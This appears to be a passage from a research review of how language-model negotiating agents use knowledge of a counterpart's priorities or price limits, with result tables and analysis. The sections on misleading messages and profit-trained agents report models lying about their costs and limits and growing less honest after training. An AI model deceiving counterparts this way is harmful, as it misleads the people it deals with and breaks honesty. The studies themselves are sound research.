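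The agent Shochan won with an average score of 0.4051. It adapted to both the type of scenario and the opponent, and when a concession would help the counterpart more than it hurt Shochan, it conceded gradually instead of waiting for the end. Shochan also won the separate prize for deals closest to the Nash bargaining solution, which represents an even-handed result. The runner-up, UOAgent, scored 0.4038 with a strategy that based its demands only on time, not on the counterpart's behavior. AgentRenting2024, which used neural networks to estimate the counterpart's limit, came third with 0.3939.

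A strategy based on time could beat one that tried to learn the other agent's limit, the only thing that was hidden. An agent that refuses to move until the last few rounds reveals very little about its limit, so even a sophisticated method has little evidence to learn from. The timing of the final concessions then matters more.

### Reasoning back from the last round

If both sides are going to wait for the end, an agent can plan by reasoning backwards from the last round. BINGO, a later agent by the researcher Dave de Jonge, does this. Dividing a pie is a simple example of how the reasoning works.

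Suppose agent A has a reservation value of 0.2 and will make the last offer. It believes that the limit of its counterpart, B, is equally likely to be any share from 0 to 1. A is then in the position of the uninformed seller in the standard theory, except that it still gets 0.2 if B refuses. If A demands a share *x*, B accepts with probability 1 − *x*, so A expects

0.2 + (*x* − 0.2)(1 − *x*)

This is highest when *x* is 0.6, and A then expects 0.36.

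One round earlier, B makes the offer. A can get 0.36 on average by refusing, so it should turn down anything less. B doesn't know A's limit, but it can repeat A's calculation for every limit A might have. With limits spread evenly from 0 to 1, an A with a limit of *a* expects (1 + *a*)²/4 from the last round. B can then work out how likely A is to accept each possible offer, and compare the expected payoff from each with what it would get by waiting for A's final demand. B's expected payoff from the best option is the least it should accept from A in the round before. The agent can repeat this procedure back to the first offer. At each step it should also revise its estimate of the other side's limit, because an offer or a refusal is evidence about it.

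If A could see B's limit, its expected score would rise from 0.36 to 0.52. Seeing B's utility function adds nothing in this case.

In the 2024 league, both agents always had the same access to each other's preferences, so the league could not test whether an agent that sees its counterpart's preferences has an advantage over one that can't. The organisers also did not report how the same agents performed in the same scenarios without that access, so the scores don't show whether mutual access led to more or better deals. The 2012 experiment did give exact knowledge to only one side, but the programs that received it used it to make their offers more attractive. Researchers have since used language models to run versions of a different test, in which a program uses one-sided knowledge to demand more from a counterpart that has to guess.

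## Language models told the other side's priorities

An agent built on a language model has no fixed schedule of demands, so if it learns what its counterpart wants, it can ask for more. Cosentino and colleagues tested what such agents do with this knowledge in their simulated car sale. A buyer and a seller negotiated in English over price, delivery date, down payment, trade-in allowance, model, colour, interior, warranty, service and accessories. The experimenters drew new random weights for these issues in each negotiation. The buyer always wanted a lower price and the seller a higher one, but each also had a favourite model, colour and so on, which might or might not match the other's.

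Cosentino and colleagues tested four conditions, in which neither agent, only the buyer, only the seller or both received a list of the counterpart's critical, important and flexible terms. The list came with advice to use the counterpart's critical items as leverage and never to concede anything without getting something in return. They ran 100 negotiations in each condition with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, then repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. The scores run from 0 (walking away) to 1 (the ideal deal) and cover only completed deals, so the last column adjusts the total by counting each failed negotiation as zero.

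| Model | Who had the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Total | No deal | Total with failures as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% | 0.95 |
| Qwen3 | Only the buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% | 0.97 |
| Qwen3 | Only the seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 | Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Neither | 0.640 | 0.411 | 1.051 | 11% | 0.94 |
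| DeepSeek-R1 | Only the buyer | 0.627 | 0.448 | 1.075 | 5% | 1.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Only the seller | 0.710 | 0.395 | 1.105 | 10% | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Both | 0.681 | 0.440 | 1.120 | 8% | 1.03 |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did slightly worse. The buyer's gain is fairly solid. With Qwen3 it is 0.069, about three times the standard error of the difference (a measure of how much the result could vary by chance), and with DeepSeek-R1 it is almost the same. The seller's loss is much less certain, at under two standard errors with Qwen3 and less than half of one with DeepSeek-R1, so it is safer to conclude that informed sellers failed to gain than that the information hurt them. Giving the list only to the buyer made no clear difference to either side's score.

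Failed deals complicate this result. Each agent's walk-away point was the worst contract within its own permitted ranges, and the two agents' ranges overlapped, so every failed negotiation had a possible deal that both should have preferred to no deal. If failures count as zero, informing only the Qwen3 seller leaves the buyer no better off (0.56 compared with 0.57) and cuts the seller's average from 0.39 to 0.31. But the rise in failures from 13 to 22 percent may be due to chance. In a second experiment with the same uninformed Qwen3 agents, only 5 percent of negotiations failed. With DeepSeek-R1, informing the seller did not raise the failure rate.

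The information did help the agents create value. In the second experiment, informing both sides cut the average distance from the nearest Pareto-efficient deal from 0.084 to 0.053 with Qwen3 and from 0.109 to 0.074 with DeepSeek-R1. Both differences are around three standard errors or more. Theory predicts this benefit, but it doesn't predict that an informed seller would get none of it.

### Whether the agents understood the list

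To check whether the sellers had overlooked or misread the list, Cosentino and colleagues had a language model pick out every belief about the counterpart's wishes from the reasoning each agent wrote before its offers. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the counterpart's five most heavily weighted features and got the direction right. Informed buyers' accuracy passed 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation. Informed sellers' accuracy rose more slowly, though it also ended well above that of uninformed sellers.

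Before anyone had made an offer, one informed buyer wrote that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and annual service, which were the seller's three largest weights. The buyer added that it could push on the trade-in and the down payment because the seller cared little about them.

Informed agents could score well on this test by copying from their instructions, so it is a poor measure of how well they understand other people's wishes. It does show that they noticed the list and kept referring to it, which rules out the simplest explanation for the sellers' results, that the agents overlooked the list.

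Agents that have to infer the other side's priorities do much worse. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, ran 160 negotiations over five issues, then asked a model in each negotiator's position to identify the other side's top priority. It was right 51 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. Its answers were also biased towards its own side's priorities. When a reader with its own priorities saw the same transcript, it was right 67 percent of the time if those priorities matched the negotiator's and 52 percent if they were opposed. Better knowledge went with only slightly better deals. The more accurate half of the pairs missed 20.0 percent of the possible joint gain, and the less accurate half missed 21.3 percent.

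### Concessions that earned nothing

Cosentino and colleagues looked for the problem in the offers themselves. An agent that uses its knowledge well should give the counterpart something it wants and take something in return. They therefore measured two things each time an agent revised its offer. Let Δ be the change in a term as a fraction of its range, and let *d* be +1 if the agent believes the counterpart wants more of that term and −1 if it believes the counterpart wants less. Then

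concession = sum of max(0, *d*Δ) over the terms the agent mentioned in its reasoning

own gain = average change in the agent's own most important terms, counted as positive when it favours the agent

Suppose a seller's two most important terms are the price and the trade-in, and it believes the buyer wants the car sooner. If the seller shortens the delivery time by 20 percent of the range, its concession is 0.2. If it also raises the price by 10 percent of the range in the same offer, its gain is 0.05. If it changes only the delivery time, its gain is zero and the concession is uncompensated.

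Agents' own gain was typically zero or negative when they made a concession. With Qwen3, sellers and buyers each gained least from conceding when only their side had the list of the other's priorities. Qwen3 sellers tended to offer what they thought the buyer wanted, while Qwen3 buyers tended to hold back what they thought the seller wanted. An accommodating seller will use the list to decide what to give, which would explain why the buyer benefits. DeepSeek-R1 buyers were also accommodating, so only the sellers' behaviour was consistent across the two models.

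The measure of own gain probably exaggerates the problem. It compares an agent's offer only with that agent's previous one, so a concession looks one-sided even if the counterpart concedes something in return in its next offer. A price cut also automatically lowers the seller's own gain whenever price is one of the seller's main priorities.

The final contracts avoid both difficulties and show much the same thing. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, buyers got their choice in 63 to 91 percent of cases. Sellers who conceded on the model or interior didn't get a higher price in return. Their average price was within $1,000 of the average when the buyer conceded.

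The instructions may have encouraged this. Cosentino and colleagues' sample prompt lists the seller's preferred model, colour, interior, warranty and service as flexible, and includes an instruction to use flexible items as bargaining chips. Each of these features may have a small weight, but together they made up more than half of the total value for buyers on average, while price made up only 17 percent. Both agents were also told that making a deal is important and that they should not "let perfect be the enemy of good".

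The permitted ranges may explain some of the buyers' lead when nobody had the list. The seller's ideal price was $55,000, but the buyer could not pay more than $45,000. The seller could therefore get at most two thirds of the way from its worst price to its best, while the buyer could get up to four fifths of the way.

### The pull of the first price

In 123 sedan sales, the final price was strongly related to the first price mentioned, but only weakly related to how much either side cared about price. If the agents had been trading according to their priorities, a buyer who cared little about price should have paid more in return for better terms elsewhere.

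That correlation alone doesn't prove that the opening price caused the final one, because agents chose their own openings. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports a more direct test, with models from OpenAI and Google, that set the seller's opening price for a camera at either $550 or $520. The higher opening generally led to a higher final price, and the average price was lower still when the buyer opened. An agent that settles near the first price offered gains little from knowing its counterpart's priorities, at least on price.

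### A written plan for each trade

Cosentino and colleagues then tried to make the agents trade more deliberately. Before each offer, both agents had to write down one thing to concede, one thing to demand in return, and a package that combined them. This is the basic form of trading one issue for another, so the requirement should have helped if the agents could make such trades but didn't without a reminder.

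Telling the agents the other side's priorities didn't help. When Qwen3 agents had this information, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13 to 20 percent, and completed deals were no closer to efficient (an average distance of 0.058, compared with 0.053 without it). The deals were slightly closer to the Nash bargaining solution, but by only about one standard error. Results with DeepSeek-R1 were similar, with a smaller rise in failures.

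In one exchange, the buyer offered a 15 percent down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller replied that it would include the accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each proposed a reasonable swap, but the seller's would have removed the higher allowance the buyer wanted, and neither built on the other's offer.

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) had more success with a different aid, which had agents keep a running record of the counterpart's apparent preferences and set goals and tactics for each round. In a job negotiation between two copies of the same model, the aid raised the share of the possible joint gain they achieved from 80 to 90 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 85 to 96 percent for Grok 3. Pairs of business students averaged 87 percent. GPT-5 reached 96 percent without the aid and gained almost nothing from it. These agents had to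 infer each other's priorities, so the aid may have improved their knowledge as well as their use of it. Still, the contrast suggests that weaker models need more help planning across several offers than wording a single trade.

### Knowing and doing

A similar gap appears outside bargaining. *DialToM* (2026) tested 14 models on inferring people's states of mind from a conversation and on using such states to forecast what would happen next. All 14 did worse at forecasting, though the gap was much smaller for Gemini 3 Pro than for DeepSeek V3. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that agents in a simple grid world could act badly even when the information they needed was still present inside the model.

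*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible explanations: the model lacks the ability, has the ability but doesn't use it unless prompted, or has the right information but doesn't connect it to its choice of action. The written plan prompted the agents at every turn and still failed, which is some evidence against the second explanation but doesn't help decide between the other two.

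The cause also seems to vary between models. In *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models bargained over a price with a simulated counterpart whose known rules let the researchers calculate a near-optimal strategy. GPT-4o-mini fell far short of it, and 98 percent of the shortfall remained after the researchers revealed the counterpart's limit, urgency and bargaining stance. The same facts eliminated Claude Opus 4.7's shortfall, but giving it only accurate probabilities for them reduced the shortfall by just 1 percent. A capable model may therefore use exact facts well but still struggle to use partial information, such as a ranked list of priorities.

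### What the agents were not told

The list ended by advising the agent to know the counterpart's walk-away point and offer just enough to secure acceptance, but the prompt never gave that point. Cosentino and colleagues still judge the agents against a strategic negotiator who would leave the counterpart with barely more than its limit. An agent with only a ranking could not have calculated that deal. In the earlier example of price and delivery, a buyer who knew the seller's weights but was very unsure of its limit did best by making a generous offer. An agent's failure to push the counterpart close to its limit is therefore weak evidence of poor strategy in this experiment.

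The seller's failure to gain anything at all is stronger evidence, because none of the prompts that Cosentino and colleagues print tells either agent that its counterpart has a list. Even when both agents had one, neither had reason to think the other did. An uninformed buyer therefore could not become more guarded in advance, as the buyer who stayed at home did. The seller could safely have ignored the list and bargained as before, so a competent seller should do at least as well with the list as without it. It could also have done better, since the uninformed deals were some way from efficient and the seller could have improved its own terms without harming the buyer.

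For the same reason, the experiment can't show what happens when both sides know that one of them is informed.

### Newer models

Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 both date from 2025, and stronger models may bargain differently. Erdogan and colleagues tested ten models, several of them from late 2026, in a game where two agents swap units of two goods and each prefers the good that the other has more of. When both agents saw the other's ranking of the goods, pairs of GPT-6 Sol agents achieved 97.7 percent of the possible joint gain, while pairs of Claude Sonnet 5 agents achieved only 72.1 percent. Newer models therefore do not always use such rankings well.

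When the agents were given exact values instead of rankings, GPT-6 Sol's total fell to 90.8 percent, apparently because the agents became greedier. In markets where the second agent had more opportunity to profit at the first one's expense, counteroffers that raised the proposer's gain but shrank the total rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. The second agent's gain rose by 11 percent of the maximum total and the first agent's fell by 22 percent. This is the opposite of the Qwen3 sellers' accommodating behaviour, and it suggests that their failure to profit from information is not a permanent feature of language models.

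The two experiments differ in more than the models, however. A swap of two goods is much simpler than a ten-term contract, and Erdogan and colleagues told their agents that immediate agreement and equal gains were not objectives. Both agents in their game also had the same information in every condition. The game therefore shows that a newer model can use its knowledge of a counterpart's values to take more, but not whether it would do so if the counterpart had to guess the model's values.

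## Language models told the other side's price limit

A price limit is easier to use than a list of priorities. A seller who knows that a buyer will pay up to $2.55 for a bag of rice can hold out for $2.50 without weighing one term against another. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested whether language models do this when one agent knows both limits and the other has to guess its opponent's.

The game adds repeated rounds and written messages to the sealed-offer procedure that Chatterjee and Samuelson studied. In each round, both sides submit a price and a short message at the same time. If the prices don't allow a trade at the midpoint, the two sides see each other's offers and try again. If they have no deal after six rounds, both get nothing.

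The agents traded ten cheap staples, such as rice, salt and bananas. For each negotiation, the experimenters drew the seller's limit from the lower half of a price range and the buyer's from the upper half, so a deal within both limits was always possible. For rice, the seller's limit fell between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00. An informed agent was told the other side's exact limit and that the other side knew only a range. An uninformed agent saw only the range and could not tell that its counterpart knew more.

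Five models each played both sides, with 80 negotiations in each of the four information conditions. At least 97.5 percent of negotiations ended in a deal in every condition, so the information mainly affected how the two sides split the surplus. The table shows the seller's average share, counting failed negotiations as zero. The buyer got nearly all of the rest.

| Model | Both know | Only the seller knows | Only the buyer knows | Neither knows |
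|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

In all five models, the side that didn't know the other's price limit got more than half of the surplus. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, an uninformed buyer got 0.70 of it and an uninformed seller got 0.68. If the seller's limit for the rice were $1.65 and the buyer's were $2.55, an equal split would put the price at $2.10. At Sonnet's average shares, the price would be about $1.92 when only the seller knew both limits and $2.26 when only the buyer did.

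The last column helps isolate the effect of knowing the other side's limit. Compared with negotiations in which neither side knew it, sellers lost between 15 and 19 percent of the surplus when only they were informed, depending on the model. Buyers lost between 6 and 21 percent when only they were informed. The uninformed agents were not told that their counterparts knew their limits, so the informed agents probably lost because of how they themselves bargained. The instructions differed slightly, however. When neither side was informed, they told each agent that its counterpart had only a range to go on, which may have changed how the agents bargained and so affected the comparison.

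Miceli-Barone and colleagues describe the result as the opposite of what game theory predicts. The predictions they cite, which they use only as a rough reference, come from games in which one side makes a final offer or the two sides take turns making offers. When both sides make offers at the same time, theory allows many ways to split the gains. If both agents write down $1.90, neither can gain by changing only its own offer, and the same is true at $2.30. But as with the secret list of priorities, theory gives no reason to expect a competent seller to do worse because it knows the limit.

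### Bold openings and early concessions

The offers show where the informed agents fell behind. Miceli-Barone and colleagues measured each offer by the share of the surplus it would give the agent making it. A share of 1 means the offer is exactly at the other side's true limit, and a higher share means it is beyond that limit. The averages below combine all five models.

| Agent | Opening offer | Last offer |
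|---|---|---|
| Buyer, when both know | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Buyer who has to guess | 1.29 | 0.64 |
| Buyer, when only the buyer knows | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Seller, when both know | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Seller who has to guess | 1.46 | 0.63 |
| Seller, when only the seller knows | 0.82 | 0.32 |

Buyers who did not know the seller's minimum price opened below it in 66 percent of negotiations, and sellers who did not know the buyer's maximum opened above it in 71 percent. When both sides knew the limits, only 5 to 7 percent of opening offers were that extreme. An uninformed buyer typically opened about a fifth of the way up the range of the seller's possible minimums, which is $1.38 for rice. An uninformed seller typically opened about a fifth of the way down the range of the buyer's possible maximums.

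Suppose again that the limits are $1.65 and $2.55 and that only the seller knows both. On these averages, the buyer opens at $1.39 and the seller at $2.39. Their last offers are $1.97 from the buyer and $1.94 from the seller, so they trade at about $1.96. The buyer moves 58 cents and the seller only 45, but the buyer still gets the better price because its opening offer was much further from $2.10, the midpoint of the two limits. The midpoint of the opening offers was only $1.89.

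Informed agents also opened a little less boldly than agents in the condition where both sides knew the limits, and then conceded more. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that knowing a worthwhile deal exists makes an agent settle instead of pressing for more. That can't be the whole explanation, because uninformed agents could work out that a deal existed from the price ranges, which never overlapped. Perhaps knowing the exact limit discourages an agent from asking for more. A seller who knows that the buyer will pay at most $2.55 has no obvious reason to ask for $2.82, although a refusal in the first round carries no penalty and the higher price would be a better starting point.

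The instructions may have contributed. They gave each agent a role, a limit and a short description of the person it was playing, but no instruction to maximise its gain. The rice seller, for example, was a market vendor who wanted competitive prices and "a modest profit", which a sale at $1.96 achieves.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare the uninformed agents' ignorance to the commitments that Schelling described. The comparison is loose. Schelling's bargainer wins by being unable to concede, but the uninformed agents conceded more than informed ones did, so their ignorance worked more like a high asking price.

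Other experiments also suggest that the opening offer matters. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) ran 100 price negotiations between copies of the same model, with the seller's limit between 20 and 40 and the buyer's between 60 and 80, and found that the first proposal strongly influenced the final price. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four smaller OpenAI models negotiate a house sale in which the seller's limit was $225,000 and the buyer's was $235,000. People in the same sale typically settled at $230,000, while the models' typical prices ranged from $225,000 to $228,500. The models' openings barely changed when the experimenters varied each side's alternatives and time pressure, and sellers in a weak position still opened as high as $235,000. If a model's opening depends little on its bargaining position, giving the model a fact about that position will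 do little to improve the opening.

### Misleading messages

The informed agents tried to mislead their counterparts. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had GPT-5.2 score how honest the informed agent was about its own limit in each negotiation, from 0 (an outright lie) to 4 (helping the other side against its own interest). A score of 1 means misleading without technically lying. Informed agents averaged between 1.01 and 1.26, depending on the model and role. A second judge, GLM 5.2, gave averages between 0.91 and 1.74.

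The judges agreed less about what counts as a lie. For three of the five models, GLM 5.2 found outright lies in 10 to 25 percent of cases where one side was informed, while GPT-5.2 found them in 4 to 7 percent. One of the researchers scored 20 negotiations by hand and gave lower scores on average than any of the model judges. GPT-5.2 matched these scores exactly only 27 percent of the time. The general finding that informed agents were misleading is therefore more reliable than any particular score.

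Knowing the other side's limit doesn't seem to have made the agents dishonest. Sellers scored about as low, between 0.96 and 1.35 with GPT-5.2 as the judge, when neither side knew the other's limit. In one such negotiation, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller could profitably sell a loaf of bread for anything above $1.32. Without knowing the buyer's limit, it lied about its own costs, saying that $1.50 barely covered the flour and time. It later said it couldn't go below $2.30, and sold at that price. The buyer's limit was $2.64, so the seller took about three quarters of the surplus.

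False claims can also prevent a deal. In a negotiation reported by Erdogan and colleagues, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 told a GPT-5.1 buyer that offers of 23.3, 25 and 26 were below its cost. The buyer valued the good at 26.6 and reasoned privately that the cost was probably a little above 25. The seller refused the final offer of 26, and both got nothing. A buyer who could see the seller's limit would have recognised the claims as false.

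Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that the informed agents did not get better deals by being dishonest. Part of their evidence is that all the models averaged about half the surplus, however honest they were. This is weak evidence, because each model played against itself, so any gain in one role was a loss in the other.

The researchers got better evidence by rerunning GPT-5.2 with prices only and no messages. When only the seller was informed, removing messages lowered the buyer's share of the surplus in completed deals from about 68 to 60 percent, so the informed seller did better. When only the buyer was informed, the seller's share hardly changed, at 57 percent with messages and 56 percent without. The uninformed side stayed ahead in both cases, so the offers alone account for much of its advantage. The size of that advantage is less certain, because the uninformed seller had taken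 about 63 percent, not 57, in the original run of the same condition with messages.

### How far the result extends

In the main experiment, each model negotiated only with a copy of itself. A model that makes modest opening demands when informed may also concede easily when uninformed, so the division could change against a different model. Liang and Xu found that the division varied widely between models in a supply contract game where the buyer knows more about demand than the seller. When each model played itself, buyers averaged 40 percent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen. When leading models from different companies played each other, swapping their roles changed the division by 7 to 18 percentage points.

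The price ranges matter too. An uninformed agent could make an extreme opening offer because its instructions gave it a wide range and it knew that a deal was possible. If a rice buyer knew that the seller's limit was between $1.60 and $1.70, an offer a fifth of the way into the range would be $1.62, only three cents below a limit of $1.65. Miceli-Barone and colleagues did not vary the width of the ranges or let the two sides' ranges overlap.

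The effect does not appear in every model. With Qwen3-8B, a small model that the researchers later trained to bargain harder, sellers took more than half the surplus in all four conditions, so an uninformed buyer gained no advantage over an informed seller.

### One offer and one answer

Erdogan and colleagues found a different pattern in a game with alternating offers. A seller with a private cost and a buyer with a private value bargained over one good, and both knew that each number could be from 20 to 100. The experimenters chose 15 pairs of costs and values where a deal was worthwhile, and had the seller open some games and the buyer open others. Conversations lasted two, four or six messages, and the last could only be an acceptance or a refusal, so a two-message game was a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

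Each agent was instructed to maximise its own expected payoff, with no extra reward for fairness or agreement. In one condition, only the seller learned the other side's exact price limit, and the buyer didn't know the seller had it. In the comparison condition, coarse disclosure, both sides learned only that a profitable price existed.

In a two-message game opened by the seller, telling only the seller the buyer's price limit raised the seller's average gain in all ten models, compared with coarse disclosure. When the buyer opened, the same information left the seller's gain unchanged or lower in nine of the ten.

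Standard theory predicts most of this. Suppose the seller's cost is 30 and the buyer's value is 60. If the seller opens without knowing the buyer's value, its best price is 65, halfway between its cost and 100, but the buyer refuses and the sale is lost. An informed seller asks for just under 60 and gains almost 30. If the buyer opens instead, its best offer is 40, halfway between 20 and its value. The seller gains 10 by accepting, whether or not it knows the buyer's value.

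The comparison has a flaw, which Erdogan and colleagues acknowledge. Moving from coarse disclosure to an informed seller also takes away the buyer's assurance that a deal is possible. In theory, the buyer's best offer is still 40, because knowing that a deal is possible raises the chance of acceptance by the same proportion at every price up to the buyer's value. But language models may not reason so exactly. Where an informed seller did worse, the buyer may have offered less without the assurance, or the seller may have refused an offer it now recognised as stingy.

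In short games, the opener's advantage grew when both sides knew each other's price limits. GPT-5.1 sellers who opened a two-message game took 68.8 percent of the surplus in completed deals under coarse disclosure and 97.3 percent when both sides knew the exact numbers. When they responded instead, their share fell from 27.4 to 0.4 percent. In a similar experiment by Huang, Kessler and Niederle, people who could only accept or refuse got 39 percent of the available surplus when both sides knew the limits. GPT-5.1 apparently accepts deals that many people would reject as unfair.

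Longer conversations usually made the division more equal. On the Nash-based score that Erdogan and colleagues use, an equal split counts as 1, a 71–29 split as about 0.82 and a completely one-sided deal as 0. When both sides knew the exact numbers, Claude Opus 5.5's completed deals averaged 0.24 with two messages and 0.92 with six, while GPT-6 Sol's average rose from 0.06 to 0.83. In theory, the extra messages should make no difference, because the opener also makes the last offer in a four- or six-message game and can wait for it. Grok 4.7's results were closer to the theory. Even with six messages, its sellers took 98.7 percent of the surplus when they opened and 17.4 percent when they didn't.

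GPT-5.1 also tended to use the last offer to demand more. In six-message games against other models where both sides knew the exact numbers, it raised its demand 53 of the 70 times it reached its last offer. Under coarse disclosure, it did so 19 of 49 times.

Telling each side the other's exact limit can still help them reach a deal. In four-message games, it raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70 to 93 percent, though the average score of its completed deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24. *GLEE* (2024), an earlier set of economic games for language models, found that full information made negotiated deals fairer and more efficient. The size of the surplus may explain some of the difference. Erdogan and colleagues paired different models in six-message games and scored failed negotiations as zero. Knowing the exact limits raised every pair's average score when the surplus was small, but lowered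 the scores of all three pairs that included GPT-5.1 when it was large. Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler likewise found that information helped people most when there was little to gain from a deal.

### Order of moves and length of talk

Neither Miceli-Barone and colleagues nor Erdogan and colleagues ran the other team's game, so any explanation of why their results differ is an inference. The most plausible explanation is that a bold opening is riskier in a two-message game, where an offer beyond the other side's limit loses the deal. With six rounds, the agent can make such an offer, see it fail and then concede. In the first study, about two thirds of the uninformed agents' openings were beyond the other side's limit, and all of these would have led to no deal if the negotiations had ended after one round.

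The order of moves probably matters too. Knowing the other side's limit is most useful to an agent that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer just inside it. In the two-message game, only the opener can do this. With simultaneous offers, neither side can, so the informed agent has to win concessions by holding out, which these models did poorly. Who opens also matters in longer conversations. In the camera sales reported by *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, prices were lower when the buyer made the first offer.

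Miceli-Barone and colleagues also tried alternating offers in some preliminary runs and describe the results as "qualitatively similar", though they give no figures. This is some evidence that the order of moves isn't the main cause. If it holds up, the length of the conversation may matter more.

The instructions could also explain part of the difference, because only Erdogan and colleagues told their agents to pursue nothing but their own payoff. They also used some newer models, and without coarse disclosure, an uninformed agent could not be sure that a deal was possible. In some longer conversations, they informed only one side. These conversations come closest to the other team's setting, but the effects varied more from model to model. A direct test would give the same models the same instructions and price ranges, inform one side, and change only the order or the number of offers.

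### An early result that pointed the other way

Language models seemed to exploit knowledge of the other side's price limit well in a 2024 study. *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra take turns making offers, and the seller always made the first offer. The instructions described both agents as strategic, aggressive and completely rational, but also busy and keen to close quickly. The seller's limit was $1,000, and the results below are for buyers with limits from $2,000 to $2,900.

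When both sides knew both limits, the seller took about 78 percent of the surplus. When only the buyer knew them, the split was about even. Deng and colleagues concluded that the models could "effectively exploit asymmetric information". But the buyer knew the seller's limit in both cases, so the experiment measured what the seller, which made the first offer, lost by not knowing the buyer's limit. To measure what the buyer gained from its knowledge, they would have needed a condition in which equally impatient agents both had to guess the other's limit, and they didn't run one.

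The result still conflicts with the later finding by Miceli-Barone and colleagues that sellers did better when they didn't know the buyer's limit. The opening offers may explain why. In Deng and colleagues' sample conversations, which come from a version with patient agents, uninformed sellers with a limit of $1,000 open at $2,000. If the buyer would pay $2,900, that is barely above the equal split of $1,950, while an informed seller could open close to $2,900. Gemini had no price range to go by and probably guessed too low. The uninformed sellers in the later study knew the top of the buyer's range and usually asked for more than the buyer could pay. If this explanation is right, whether ignorance helps or hurts a language model depends on whether it makes the opening offer bolder or more timid.

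## Whether stronger or trained agents exploit what they know

Language models may fail to use what they know about a counterpart only because they haven't been trained to. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* attributes their failures in bargaining partly to ordinary training, which rewards fluency and agreeableness. If that is right, training a model to bargain for profit should help, and stronger general-purpose models may improve without that training.

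### Training on profit

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices behind high scores more likely. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way in their grocery game. Each agent's score was its own share of the surplus, or zero if it made no deal, and honesty did not affect it. The agent negotiated each scenario 16 times, and training favoured the attempts that ranked highest.

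The researchers trained a buyer that knew both price limits against an untrained seller that knew only its own, and then trained a seller with the same advantage over an untrained buyer. They used two algorithms, GRPO and CISPO. CISPO puts looser limits on how far one update can change the model. They then tested the trained agents in all four information conditions. The table shows how far training moved the price of completed deals in the trained agent's favour, as a fraction of the surplus.

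| Trained agent | Both know | Only the trained agent knows | Only the counterpart knows | Neither knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer (GRPO) | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Buyer (CISPO) | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Seller (GRPO) | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Seller (CISPO) | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

Training made both buyers and sellers much tougher, but only the buyer seems to have learned to use its knowledge. The buyer improved more than twice as much when only it knew the limits as when neither side did. In a smaller set of runs, trained buyers took 65 to 72 percent of the surplus in completed deals when only they knew the limits, and 43 to 48 percent when neither side did. The untrained model took about a third in both cases. This comparison may overstate how well the trained buyers use the information, because they had practised only with it.

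Trained sellers got about the same price whether or not they knew the buyer's limit. The GRPO seller took about 94 percent of the surplus in completed deals either way. The CISPO seller pushed the average price slightly past the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money on average. If the seller's limit for a bag of rice were $1.65 and the buyer's were $2.55, that price would be about $2.57. The CISPO seller's prices were just as high when neither side was informed. It had apparently learned that this untrained buyer would keep raising its bid, even past the limit in the buyer's instructions.

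These demands also led to fewer deals. In the condition the sellers had trained in, the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell by 13 percentage points with GRPO and 28 with CISPO. Knowing the limit may have prevented some failures. The CISPO seller reached a deal in 76 percent of negotiations when only it was informed and 63 percent when only the buyer was, although the buyer's knowledge could also explain that difference.

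After training, the informed agents were also more misleading. Untrained agents scored about 2 on the judge's honesty scale from 0 to 4. Training lowered the buyers' scores by about 0.35 and the sellers' by 0.44 and 0.72. It is less clear that deception earned the extra profit. When the researchers removed the messages, the CISPO buyer's share in its training condition dropped from about 72 to 51 percent, but the GRPO buyer's stayed at 65 percent. The CISPO seller still got very high prices without messages, but it closed only 30 percent of negotiations instead of 76 percent.

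Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a single model to play both roles against itself, in every information condition. The result favoured sellers, most of all when only the buyer was informed. In that condition, sellers took 82 to 87 percent of the surplus in completed deals, compared with about 60 percent when only the seller was informed. Knowing more therefore helped the buyer little against a seller trained alongside it. More negotiations also failed. With CISPO, the total gain when only the buyer was informed fell from 90 to 83 percent of the maximum.

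The price effects of training kept the same direction for goods costing up to $10,000. But all these results come from one small model with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, so a larger model trained on the same score might learn something different.

### When practice undoes imitation

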